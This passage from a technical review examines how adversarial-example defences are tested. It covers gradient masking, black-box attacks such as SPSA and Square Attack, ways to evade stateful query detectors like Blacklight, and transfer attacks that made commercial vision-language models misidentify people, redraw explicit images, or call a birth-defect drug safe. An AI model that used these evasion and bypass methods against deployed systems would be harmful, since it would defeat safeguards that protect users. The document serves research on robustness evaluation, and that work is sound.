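Nobody can calculate the last term exactly for a large network, but a stronger attack can give an upper bound on it, and therefore a lower bound on the obscurity.

Their gradient-free attack was SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, a method from 1992. It tries to reduce $f(x)$, the lead of the correct label's raw score over the best rival:

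1. Draw random directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, in which every entry is either +1 or −1.
2. For each direction, shift every value in the image by a small amount $\delta$, once along the direction and once against it. Query the model on both images and compute
$$g_i = \frac{f(x + \delta v_i) - f(x - \delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i$$
3. Average the $g_i$ and move the image a short way in the opposite direction.
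4. Bring any value that has left the permitted range back to its limit, and return to step 1.

SPSA estimates the gradient, and differs from the NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues mainly in using ±1 noise instead of bell-curve noise. The difference hardly matters in practice. With 2,048 estimates per step, both attacks reduced an undefended ResNet-50 to 2% accuracy, while ZOO's value-by-value method left it at 43%. For the re-tests, Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 estimates per step for up to 100 steps. They used far more than most query attacks do because they wanted the strongest possible test and were not trying to save queries.

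| Defence | Limit | Accuracy in the earlier type of test | Accuracy after the re-test | Attack in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75% | below 10% | SPSA |
| JPEG compression, ImageNet | 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | Gradient, averaged over random draws |
| Guided denoiser, ImageNet | 2/255 | 75% | 0% | Ordinary gradient |
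| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

The PixelDefend result comes from only 100 images, because the defence is slow and SPSA has to run it thousands of times. It is still convincing because Athalye and colleagues got 9% accuracy with a repaired gradient. The two teams used different attacks and implementations of the defence. They also started from different claimed accuracies, 46% and 75%, because the earlier attacks differed in strength.

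The guided denoiser, a network that removes perturbations before classification, fell furthest on re-testing, though gradient masking was not the cause. It had won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of it. Its developers' white-box test was flawed because it used adversarial examples made on the undefended classifier. The denoiser is differentiable from end to end, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy fell to zero.

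They broke a detector in much the same way. The detector used a generative model to flag images with low likelihood, and it caught 99.7% of ordinary adversarial examples while flagging 1% of real photographs. When the attack also optimised for high likelihood, the detector caught none. This confirms, at least for perturbed images and gradient attacks, the earlier worry that an attacker can optimise against a likelihood check.

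Adversarial training performed well. SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against it, and fooled the network on only 0.2% of the images where PGD had failed. If this network's gradients were misleading, one would expect a search over larger distances to find many adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

### Does gradient estimation fail on these defences?

Alzantot and colleagues ran GenAttack, their genetic algorithm, against several defended networks. Every attack aimed for a random target label.

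| Defence | Dataset | Limit | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer brightness levels | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 93% | 2,796 |
| Fewer brightness levels | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 16,301 |
| JPEG compression | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 88% | 3,541 |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 0.15 | 89% | 23,822 |
| Dropping random pixels and filling them in | CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 70% | 188,416 |
| Training on perturbed images from other models | ImageNet | 0.05 | 95% | 21,966 |

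The fifth defence acts at random, so GenAttack had to query each candidate 32 times and average the results. The defence also cut the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 80% to 40%, so it would be a poor choice even if it worked. The last defence had done very well against transfer attacks, but it only doubled the number of queries GenAttack needed.

Direct search can get past rounding and compression. Alzantot and colleagues also claim that attacks based on gradient estimation, including ZOO and NES, can't be directly applied when a defence isn't differentiable. As evidence, they report that ZOO succeeded on 8% of ImageNet pictures with reduced brightness levels and on none with JPEG compression. But ZOO succeeded on only 18% against the same network with no defence.

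SPSA estimates gradients too, and it reduced a JPEG-defended network to 0% accuracy. That one success is enough to refute the claim that such attacks "cannot" work against this kind of defence, even though the SPSA and GenAttack experiments aren't comparable in difficulty. SPSA could produce any wrong label but could change each value by at most 2/255, while GenAttack had to produce a particular label and could change each value by up to about 38/255.

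The staircase example suggests what went wrong for ZOO. ZOO changes one value at a time and compares points 0.0002 apart. If the steps were 0.125 wide, those points would lie on different steps only 0.16% of the time, and the rest of its estimates would be zero. SPSA shifts all the values at once, so even if each shift is small compared with a step, thousands of values will be close enough to an edge to cross it and change the output. The same reasoning should apply to JPEG, although it rounds combinations of neighbouring pixels rather than single pixels.

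### Warning signs

Researchers would like to spot masking without inventing a new attack for every defence. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- One large gradient step fools the model more often than many small ones.
- An attacker with less access does better than one with white-box access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images. It should always succeed, since it could turn every picture into the same grey square.
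- Sampling 100,000 or more random points near an image turns up adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit doesn't lead to more successes.

The second sign underlies a common rule that an attack without gradients should not do better than one that uses them. A white-box attacker can do everything a more restricted attacker can, so if the restricted attacker does better, the white-box attack was badly designed for that model.

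Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) found a case of gradient masking in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*. Differentially private training limits how much a model can reveal about any one training example by capping each example's influence and adding noise. Earlier work had suggested that some settings also made networks more robust. On certain MNIST networks trained this way, PGD's success rate levelled off below 100%, however many steps it took. But the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, fooled one of these networks on 95.3% of digits, compared with 19.1% for an ordinary network under the same perturbation limit. Most of the private network's gradients were zero, and the rest were enormous. The researchers chose the settings to show the effect, so this is an extreme example.

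Breaking the rule is strong evidence of masking, but a defence that follows it may still mask its gradient. Gomes ran PGD, SPSA and a stronger set of attacks called AutoAttack on the same CIFAR-10 networks, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training method | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 29.5% | 39% | 27.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 67% | 39% |
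| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 73% | 39% |
| Capped gradients during training | 11.5% | 41% | 0% |

For Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, the PGD and SPSA figures differ by half a percentage point, which is negligible in a test of this size. Someone who ran only those two attacks might conclude that the networks were among the most robust ever trained. The rule fails even more clearly on the last network. SPSA did much worse than PGD, as it should on a model that doesn't hide its gradient, yet the network had no robustness at all.

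The rule fails when the gradient-free attack is also weak, because that attack and one that relies on the masked gradient can easily fail on the same images. Gomes ran SPSA for 15 steps with 256 estimates per step, a total of less than 1% of the maximum that Uesato and colleagues allowed.

Doubling the perturbation limit to 16/255 lowered Feature Scatter's accuracy under PGD only from 67.5% to 61.5%, whereas most of the other published defences in the comparison lost 25 percentage points or more. Such a small drop is another of the five signs and would have raised suspicion.

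Developers nevertheless cite such tests as proof. *REGroup* (2020) reports that its defence performed well against SPSA, the Boundary Attack and an attack that rotates and shifts images, and concludes that the defence doesn't mask gradients. That conclusion may be correct, but the failure of these three attacks can't prove it.

### Why an attack can only lower the estimate

A successful attack proves that an image has an adversarial version, but a failed attack may have missed one. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and each new attack can lower that bound or leave it unchanged.

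A tester should therefore combine attacks image by image. Suppose PGD fools a model on 50 of 100 images and a random search fools it on 45, including 10 that PGD missed. Measured separately, the attacks give robust accuracies of 50% and 55%, but together they fool the model on 60 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 40%. Athalye and colleagues recommend this way of counting. They also point out that a defender has to show that no attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and they left two ICLR papers out of their study because those papers offered such proofs.

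*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes how AutoAttack, introduced by Croce and Hein in 2020, turned these ideas into a standard test. AutoAttack runs two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, a gradient attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which gives some protection against masking because it never uses a gradient. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

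A fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness specific to one defence. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues therefore argued in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that testers should use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They call tests with non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" and advise developers to ask what attack could defeat their defence. Tramèr and colleagues made a similar case in 2020. Gomes cites their finding that small changes to an existing attack can sometimes break a defence that relies on masking.

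The success of an adaptive attack depends on the tester's skill and effort. Developers who want their defence to succeed may stop attacking it too early, and nobody can tell from a high accuracy figure whether they did.

### Randomness, noise and the cost of a proper test

These lessons have been available since 2018, but researchers keep finding new defences that hide the gradient. One recent defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", gives a network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that the defence's randomness and its way of combining predictions cause severe gradient masking. They used standard adaptive methods to reduce its robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from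 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

Re-tests can be wrong too. In an earlier version of the paper, a bug made the perturbations ten times larger than the limit allowed. The figures above include Zhang and colleagues' correction. The defence still does badly, though an undefended network would typically score close to zero.

Diffusion purification has been harder to assess. DiffPure adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove it along with, ideally, any adversarial perturbation, and then classifies the result. Its developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, *ADBM* (2024) explains that they used an approximate gradient, because DiffPure runs a large network dozens of times per image and backpropagating through all those runs took too much memory.

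Later tests have disagreed about the true figure for DiffPure. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), attacked it through a version of the process with fewer denoising steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reports 55.96% with exact gradients, obtained by recomputing some values instead of storing them. It also reports that a related defence, GDMP, fell from a claimed 90.10% to 40.97%. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), another evaluation had put DiffPure at around 46.84%.

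Exact gradients can give one of the higher numbers because an attack on a random defence also depends on how many steps it takes and how many random runs it averages. *ADBM* argues that earlier tests of DiffPure remained insufficient even after these improvements. Every figure is an upper bound, so the lowest is the most informative, provided the tests used the same limit and the same version of the defence. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses under correct gradients and proper sampling.

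A gradient-free search would avoid the memory problem but would still be slow. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, timed Lee and Kim's version of purification at over an hour for 100 images on one graphics card, or about 36 seconds each. At that speed, a search with 10,000 queries would take about four days for a single image. Uesato and colleagues had already noted that slowness can be a form of obscurity, because it leaves open whether a longer search would have succeeded. Slowness does not make a defence more robust against an attacker with more time or computers.

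### Compression: a disputed case

Räber and colleagues tested a different defence, in which a neural network compresses and reconstructs each image before classification. Their results for one such network, Hyperprior, clearly illustrate shattered gradients. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Attack on the Hyperprior defence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
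| None | 78.73% |
| PGD through the compression network | 78.84% |
| PGD on the classifier alone, ignoring the defence | 48.76% |
| PGD that treats compression as doing nothing in the backward pass | 10.94% |
| PGD with a second network imitating the compression in the backward pass | 0.98% |

PGD with the true gradient had no effect. When Räber and colleagues replaced that gradient with random noise, they got almost the same result. An attacker who didn't know about the defence did far better than one who had its weights, which is the second warning sign.

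Räber and colleagues argue that compression networks trained to produce realistic pictures are different. These networks fill in plausible details, such as the texture of leaves, which may cover up a perturbation. One of them, CRDR in its high-realism setting, kept 35.88% accuracy under PGD with the true gradient. The imitation gradient was less effective, leaving 47.62%. They conclude that this robustness doesn't come from masking. They also note that accuracy falls close to zero when the limit on the perturbation is large enough.

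Neither observation rules out masking. Feature Scatter's accuracy also fell to zero in Gomes's unlimited attack, although PGD greatly overestimated its robustness at 8/255. The main comparison used only ten PGD steps. In a separate test on 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy fell from 36.10% with ten steps to 20.84% with 100 and 19.22% with 400. The decline seems to be levelling off, and the realistic version stayed well above the unrealistic one, which ended at 7.68%. Realism therefore probably helps, but less than the headline result suggests. The comparison didn't include a gradient-free search, which would be a useful check and a practical one, because this defence takes only a fraction of a second per image.

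### Zero gradients with no defence at all

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gradient masking in undefended networks. They trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot paper. The classifiers used common designs, not the software of any real voting machine. On a small ResNet trained on clearly marked and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 images tested.

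The cause is rounding inside the computer. For the usual loss, the derivative with respect to each class score is the confidence in that class minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the other. Suppose the score for "marked" is 110 higher than the score for "blank". The confidence in "blank" should be about $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$, but the smallest positive number that the standard 32-bit format can store is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The confidences become exactly 1 and 0, and both derivatives vanish:

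$$(1, 0) - (1, 0) = (0, 0)$$

These zeros pass back through all the earlier layers, so every pixel gets a gradient of zero and PGD has no direction to step in. The task is so easy that ordinary training pushes the scores this far apart.

Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem by using a loss based on the raw scores, which is easy with white-box access. The gap of 110 between the raw scores still changes slightly when a pixel changes, even though the confidences don't.

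An attacker who can see only the confidences would be worse off. Small changes to the image would return exactly 1 and 0 every time, so gradient estimation and direct search would have no differences to measure. A label-only attack that starts from a filled-in bubble and moves towards an empty one would avoid this problem. So searching without a gradient helps only if the model's outputs still carry information, and some defences deliberately interfere with those outputs.

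Mahmood and colleagues write that, as far as they know, all previous examples of masking came from defences against adversarial examples. But Boenisch and colleagues had found an example in private training four years earlier. Both cases suggest that testers should check for masking even when a network has no defence that could obviously cause it.

### The same mistake in privacy research

A weak test can make any defence against an adaptable attacker look better than it is, including defences for language models. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found this problem in research on protecting training data, as they report in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*. In a model inversion attack, someone with a face classifier's weights tries to reconstruct what the people in its training set look like. The attacker follows the classifier's gradient to adjust the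 input code of an image generator until the classifier recognises the generated face as the chosen person.

Several defences change the gradients that this attack relies on, but developers had usually tested them with the attack's standard settings. Smith and colleagues changed the loss and made the steps ten times larger. The table shows how often a separate classifier identified the reconstructed face as the right person.

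| Defence | Standard attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

The adapted attack also works better on the undefended model, so part of the increase comes from the attack being stronger. A fairer measure of each defence is how much it reduces the success rate compared with the undefended model. NegLS appeared to reduce it by about 72 percentage points, but under the adapted attack the reduction is about 28. For Trap-MID, the reduction falls from about 42 points to about 10.

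## Tests of defences that distort scores or watch for queries

An attacker who searches by query learns about a model only from its answers, so a service can disrupt the search by altering or withholding those answers. Most of these defences can be added to a trained classifier without retraining it. They can slow an attack without preventing it, and published tests don't always distinguish between these two outcomes.

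### Random noise on every query

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add a little Gaussian noise to each image before classifying it. An ordinary user who submits a photograph once will usually get the same label as without the noise. An attacker has to compare the answers for two nearly identical images, and the noise can hide the difference between those answers.

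Suppose a change to the image lowers the correct label's lead by 0.01, while the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.05. About 44% of the time, the attacker will misjudge whether the change helped. A change with ten times the effect would reduce the error rate to about 8%. Averaging 100 answers for each image would do the same, but would take 100 times as many queries.

The defence therefore depends on how large the noise is compared with the attacker's changes. Qin and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the attack's error rises with this ratio. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, object that a defender needs a lower limit, because an upper limit doesn't show that an attack must do badly.

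In the main tests, attackers could change each colour value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and make 10,000 queries per image. Qin and colleagues tuned each attack to the defence by adjusting the size of the attack's changes and averaging up to ten answers. With noise of 0.02, Square Attack's failure rate rose from 2% to 11.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 10.1% on ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 96.6% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.9% to 73.0% on ImageNet. The noise worked better against some other attacks, such as SimBA, whose failure rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 4% to 54.9%.

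Averaging out the noise helped Square Attack more than NES. Averaging ten answers cut Square Attack's failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1% within the same 10,000 queries. NES still failed on 34.2% of CIFAR-10 images with ten times as many queries, compared with 48.4% without averaging. Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging does little to defeat the noise, which is roughly true of NES but not of Square Attack.

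In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) tested eight attacks and reported that even small noise can neutralize most of them. Qin and colleagues think this overestimates how well small noise works, because NES almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the changes it used to probe the network were as large as the noise. Larger noise reduces accuracy more unless the network was trained on noisy images. After such training, noise of 0.05 raised Square Attack's failure rate to 37.8% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.6% on ImageNet.

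A defender can also add the noise to the outputs of the network's intermediate layers. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) reports that this improves resistance to both score-based and label-only attacks, with little loss of accuracy.

### A score curve that points the wrong way

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, leave the image alone and change the scores that the model returns. Let $L$ be the true lead of the top raw score over the runner-up. Their defence divides the possible leads into intervals of length 6 and reverses the order within each interval. The reported lead is

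$$R = 6\,(2\lfloor L/6 \rfloor + 1) - L$$

Suppose the model labels a picture "cat" and the attacker wants any other label. All the images in this table keep the label "cat".

| True lead of "cat" | 8 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported lead | 10 | 11 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose a hill-climbing search starts at a true lead of 7, which is reported as 11. A change that lowers the true lead to 5 lowers the reported lead to 1, so the search keeps it. The next helpful change lowers the true lead to 4 but raises the reported lead to 2, so the search rejects it. A harmful change that raises the true lead to 5.5 lowers the reported lead to 0.5, so the search accepts it. The true lead drifts up towards 6 and the search gets stuck there, unless a single change removes the whole lead.

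Square Attack, given 2,500 queries and a perturbation limit of 8/255, cut an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.78% to 0.09%. The reversed-curve defence kept accuracy at 80.59%, compared with 49.15% for input noise and 67.44% for an adversarially trained network. On an ImageNet network with a limit of 4/255, the defence raised accuracy under attack from 9.25% to 62.51%. It did not reduce either network's accuracy on ordinary pictures.

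The defence also adjusts the scores so that the top confidence stays realistic. Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 3.52% to 2.46% on CIFAR-10. But the method includes temperature scaling, which the undefended network did not have, so the improvement probably did not come from the distortion itself. Individual confidences can still change a lot. In a two-class model, reporting a true lead of 5 as 1 lowers the confidence from 99.3% to 73.1%.

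An attacker who suspects a reversed curve can search in the opposite direction. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that this cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 100 queries from 81.36% to 57.31%. Their proposed alternative, a curve that rises in some places and falls in others, kept accuracy at 76.41% against the same tactic. They argued that adaptive attacks would be hard to design because a real attacker doesn't know which defence is in use.

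Fu and colleagues got past both curves by alternately lowering and raising the reported lead, switching direction whenever progress stopped. The attacker doesn't need to know the shape of the curve.

### Breaking the curve into dashes

Fu and colleagues designed their Dashed Line Defense to resist this tactic. It also uses intervals of length 6, but each interval has two branches. For true leads between 0 and 6, the reported lead is one of

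$$R_{\text{upper}} = 1.8 + 0.7L \qquad \text{or} \qquad R_{\text{lower}} = 1.8 - 0.3L$$

The defence switches branches every 0.12 of true lead, so it reports true leads of 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 and 4.8 as 5.37, 0.30, 5.23 and 0.36. For a search that tries to lower the reported lead, moving from 5.1 to 5.0 looks like a large improvement, after which 4.9 and 4.8 both look worse. If the search starts raising the reported lead instead, it moves to the upper branch, where lower true leads look worse again because their reported leads are also lower.

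Fu and colleagues tested four search rules, all built on Square Attack, with a limit of 0.05 and 2,500 queries. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that a WideResNet-50 had classified correctly.

| Search rule | No defence | Input noise (0.02) | Reversed curve | Wavy curve | Dashed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the reported lead | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
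| Switch direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept worse changes half the time | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Simulated annealing sometimes accepts worse changes, though less often as the search goes on. It was the most effective of the four against the dashed curve, but accuracy was still 60.9%, the highest worst-case accuracy of any defence in the table.

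However, annealing is a weak attack. It left the undefended network with 58.1% accuracy, compared with 1.6% for ordinary Square Attack. The dashed curve raised accuracy against annealing by less than three percentage points, so the 60.9% may be due more to the weak attack than to the defence. Fu and colleagues call the result a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its choice, but this holds only for the attacks and defences they tried. None of the four rules averages repeated answers, so the figures for input noise are probably too high.

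They also prove a limit on how often the ordinary search can succeed against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. If each change moves the true lead by less than $\epsilon$ and the search starts with a lead of at least 6, the probability of success is at most

$$0.5^{\lfloor (6-\epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor}$$

This is 1 in 2,048 when $\epsilon$ is 0.5, but 1 in 4 when $\epsilon$ is 2. The ordinary search fooled the defended network on more than a quarter of the photographs, so assuming small steps is probably unrealistic for many of them.

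An attacker can expose both branches of the randomised version by submitting the same image repeatedly, and Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version for this reason. They say that seeing both branches takes five queries on average, but the correct figure is three, the same as for tossing a coin until both sides have come up. However, anyone who works out the settings of a fixed curve can undo it, since each reported lead corresponds to only one true lead, and the same is true of the reversed curve. Fu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the settings.

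### Tilting the gradient that the scores imply

The Gradient Confusion Defense of Javeri and colleagues uses the model's gradients to choose the confidences the model returns. It searches for confidences whose implied gradient points as far as possible from the true one, while keeping the top label unchanged and limiting the total change in the confidences.

In tests with 1,000 queries and a limit of 0.05, it reduced Square Attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71%. The wavy curve reduced it to 43.41% and input noise to 80.52%. On ViT-B/16, the ImageNet transformer, the wavy curve did better, at 26.74% compared with 33.83%. The successful attacks on CIFAR-10 took 11 queries on average, so most of them probably worked before the distorted scores could do much to mislead the search.

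The explanation given for the method only partly fits the evidence. Along the path of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the implied gradient differed from the true one by 25 to 28 degrees on average. Even at 28 degrees, a small step makes 88% as much progress as one in the right direction, and a random search would misjudge only about 16% of small changes. An error this small seems unlikely to explain the whole drop in success, so sudden jumps in the returned confidences may also matter.

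Javeri and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averaged ten answers and succeeded 24.04% of the time, and the other reversed direction when stuck and succeeded 30.12% of the time. Averaging can't help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same image. The ordinary Square Attack succeeded 33.83% of the time. If all three attacks had the same limit, both adaptive attacks were weaker than the ordinary one, and these tests provide little evidence that the defence resists a well-informed attacker.

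Labels and accuracy did not change, but the confidences changed a lot. On ImageNet, the total change across all labels averaged 0.58, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of confidence from some labels to others. That is above the intended limit of 0.5 and about twice the figure for the wavy curve. Javeri and colleagues report about 15% more computing time, but they do not report calibration error, which matters to users who rely on the confidences.

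### Attackers who ignore the scores

A defence that changes scores but not labels has no effect on a label-only attack. Chen, Huang and colleagues consider such attacks too inefficient to be a major threat, but their results show that the threat depends on the limit.

With 2,500 queries and an L2 limit of 1.5, a label-only attack called RamBo left an undefended CIFAR-10 network 94.10% accurate. With a limit of 2.5, about the same as changing every colour value by 11.5/255, accuracy fell to 10.38%. At this larger limit, the reversed curve appeared to keep accuracy at 63.46% under Square Attack. But RamBo would get almost the same labels from the defended network, so that network's true robust accuracy is at most about 10%.

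A service that distorts its scores can't be safer than one that returns only labels, because an attacker can ignore the scores. At best, the distortion forces attackers to use slower label-only methods while still giving ordinary users some idea of the model's confidence.

### Recognising an attack from its queries

Query attacks submit many similar images, which an operator can look for. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a record of each user's queries. A small network turns every image into 256 numbers, so similar images get similar numbers. The detector measures the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar earlier ones, and closes the account if that distance is too small.

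They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of CIFAR-10's training images if someone submitted them all in random order. At that rate, a customer who sent 10,000 unrelated pictures could expect about ten false alarms.

The tests used targeted, label-only attacks that could change each pixel by at most 0.05. The Boundary Attack succeeded every time but triggered an average of 288 detections over 14,720 queries. That is one every 51 queries, the highest rate possible with this detector. If an attacker loses an account at each detection, making one adversarial image would take hundreds of accounts.

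The researchers also tried to evade their own detector by disguising each query, for example by changing its brightness. The best disguise used a network trained to make images look different to the detector without changing their labels. That attack succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 detections on average.

Later detectors are designed for attackers who can easily open new accounts. Blacklight, for example, compares each query with recent queries from all accounts and rejects near-duplicates instead of closing accounts. Its developers reported that no attack succeeded, even when the attacker disguised the queries.

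But a rejection gives the attacker information. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) used rejections to learn how different two queries must be to avoid rejection, then spaced their queries just far enough apart. They tested six attacks on 100 images per setting, with at most 100,000 queries each and a limit of 0.05. The table shows three of the attacks against Blacklight.

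| Dataset | Attack | Success, ordinary | Success, adapted | Mean queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | NES, targeted | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| ImageNet | NES, targeted | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump, targeted, label-only | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |

Making Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold increased false alarms from 0.2% to 0.9% of ordinary images, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Returning random labels instead of rejections would hide some information, but a customer who submitted the same picture twice could get a wrong answer. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given rate of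 false alarms.

Detectors also miss transfer attacks, because these need no practice queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner combined their detector with adversarial training on images made with other models. This cut the success rate of one transfer attack from 73.8% to 14.4%, but raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%.

### Robustness and the cost of an attack

Like gradient masking, these defences don't remove adversarial images, but they can make a model seem more robust in tests than it is. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't improve worst-case robustness but would still raise a model's score on AutoAttack.

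The comparison is less apt for defences that are claimed only to make attacks more expensive. The masking defences that failed in 2018 were supposed to withstand attackers who had the model's weights. A company that keeps its weights secret can charge for queries, limit them and close accounts, so raising the number of queries an attack needs may have value even if every image can still be attacked. Such a claim needs a price and a stated query budget, because accuracy after 1,000 or 2,500 queries doesn't show what happens after 100,000.

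Feng and colleagues estimate that Blacklight raises the number of queries NES needs on CIFAR-10 from about 900 to about 1,500, which adds less than a dollar at the prices of commercial services. The largest increase they found was about $18 per image, for targeted label-only attacks on ImageNet.

Cost estimates can also become outdated quickly. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner estimated that avoiding their detector would raise the cost of one adversarial image from about $20 to $1,500, based on an attack that triggered 97 detections. Four years later, Feng and colleagues ran a targeted HopSkipJump attack on the same detector without disguising its queries. The attack used only the model's predicted labels, succeeded on every image and needed an average of 21 accounts, although the two teams measured the size of the image changes differently.

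## Evidence from deployed systems and real attackers

Nearly all the attacks described so far ran on models that researchers had downloaded or trained themselves. A deployed service adds obstacles such as fees, extra filters and staff who close accounts. Researchers have fooled several such services, but there is little evidence that criminals use the same methods.

### Early tests on commercial services

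In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues tried their query attack on Google Cloud Vision, a paid service that labels pictures. It was a harder target than an ImageNet classifier because it returned a varying number of labels, its scores weren't probabilities, and the full set of possible labels was unknown. They still altered a photograph of skiers so that the service labelled it "dog".

Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on two models from the company Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. They used only the top label each model returned, and they changed that label for several pictures.

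Both tests were demonstrations on a few images. They proved that an outsider could fool a commercial classifier without its gradient, but they did not establish how often this would work or how many queries it would typically take. They are also eight years old, so they are weak evidence about the services companies sell now.

### Images made on public models

Transfer attacks, which need no practice queries, also work on current commercial systems. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used publicly available CLIP models to make adversarial images, then tested them on commercial vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. These included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, all released in early 2026.

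The method is ordinary PGD. It starts from a picture $x_0$ and moves its embedding towards that of a target $t$, which can be another picture or a phrase, on several CLIP models $f$ at once:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_{f} s\big(f(x), f(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le 8/255$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity that CLIP uses to compare embeddings. The table shows the three tests that covered several models.

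| Test | Altered images | Models tested | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model gives a public figure the name the attacker chose | 90 | Four, not including GPT-5.4 or Claude | 22.2% to 54.4% |
| Model agrees to redraw an explicit picture | 100 | Three image generators | 70% to 100% |
| Model calls a famous historical photograph fake | 8, each shown five times | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude | 37.5% to 100% |

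The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 100% across six models, which comes from the first two tests. Those tests did not include Claude Opus 4.6. Its 37.5% in the third test was the lowest of the six.

The first two tests are good evidence because a model would rarely output one particular wrong name by accident, and all three image generators had rejected every explicit picture before the researchers altered it.

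The third test is harder to interpret because the photographs had been altered, and the models could sometimes tell. When Zhang and colleagues showed models an original beside its altered copy and asked which one had been manipulated, the models picked the altered one and mentioned visible noise. A model that calls a noisy photograph fake may therefore be reacting to the noise rather than to the target phrase, "fake news". Testing perturbations of the same size with an unrelated target would help separate the two explanations.

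In another example, the researchers perturbed a picture of an acne drug that can cause birth defects so that it resembled a prenatal supplement to CLIP. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered in all five attempts that the drug was safe during pregnancy, while Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the drug and gave a warning. This was only one picture, and the perturbation limit had to be raised to 32/255 because the models could otherwise read the text on the box.

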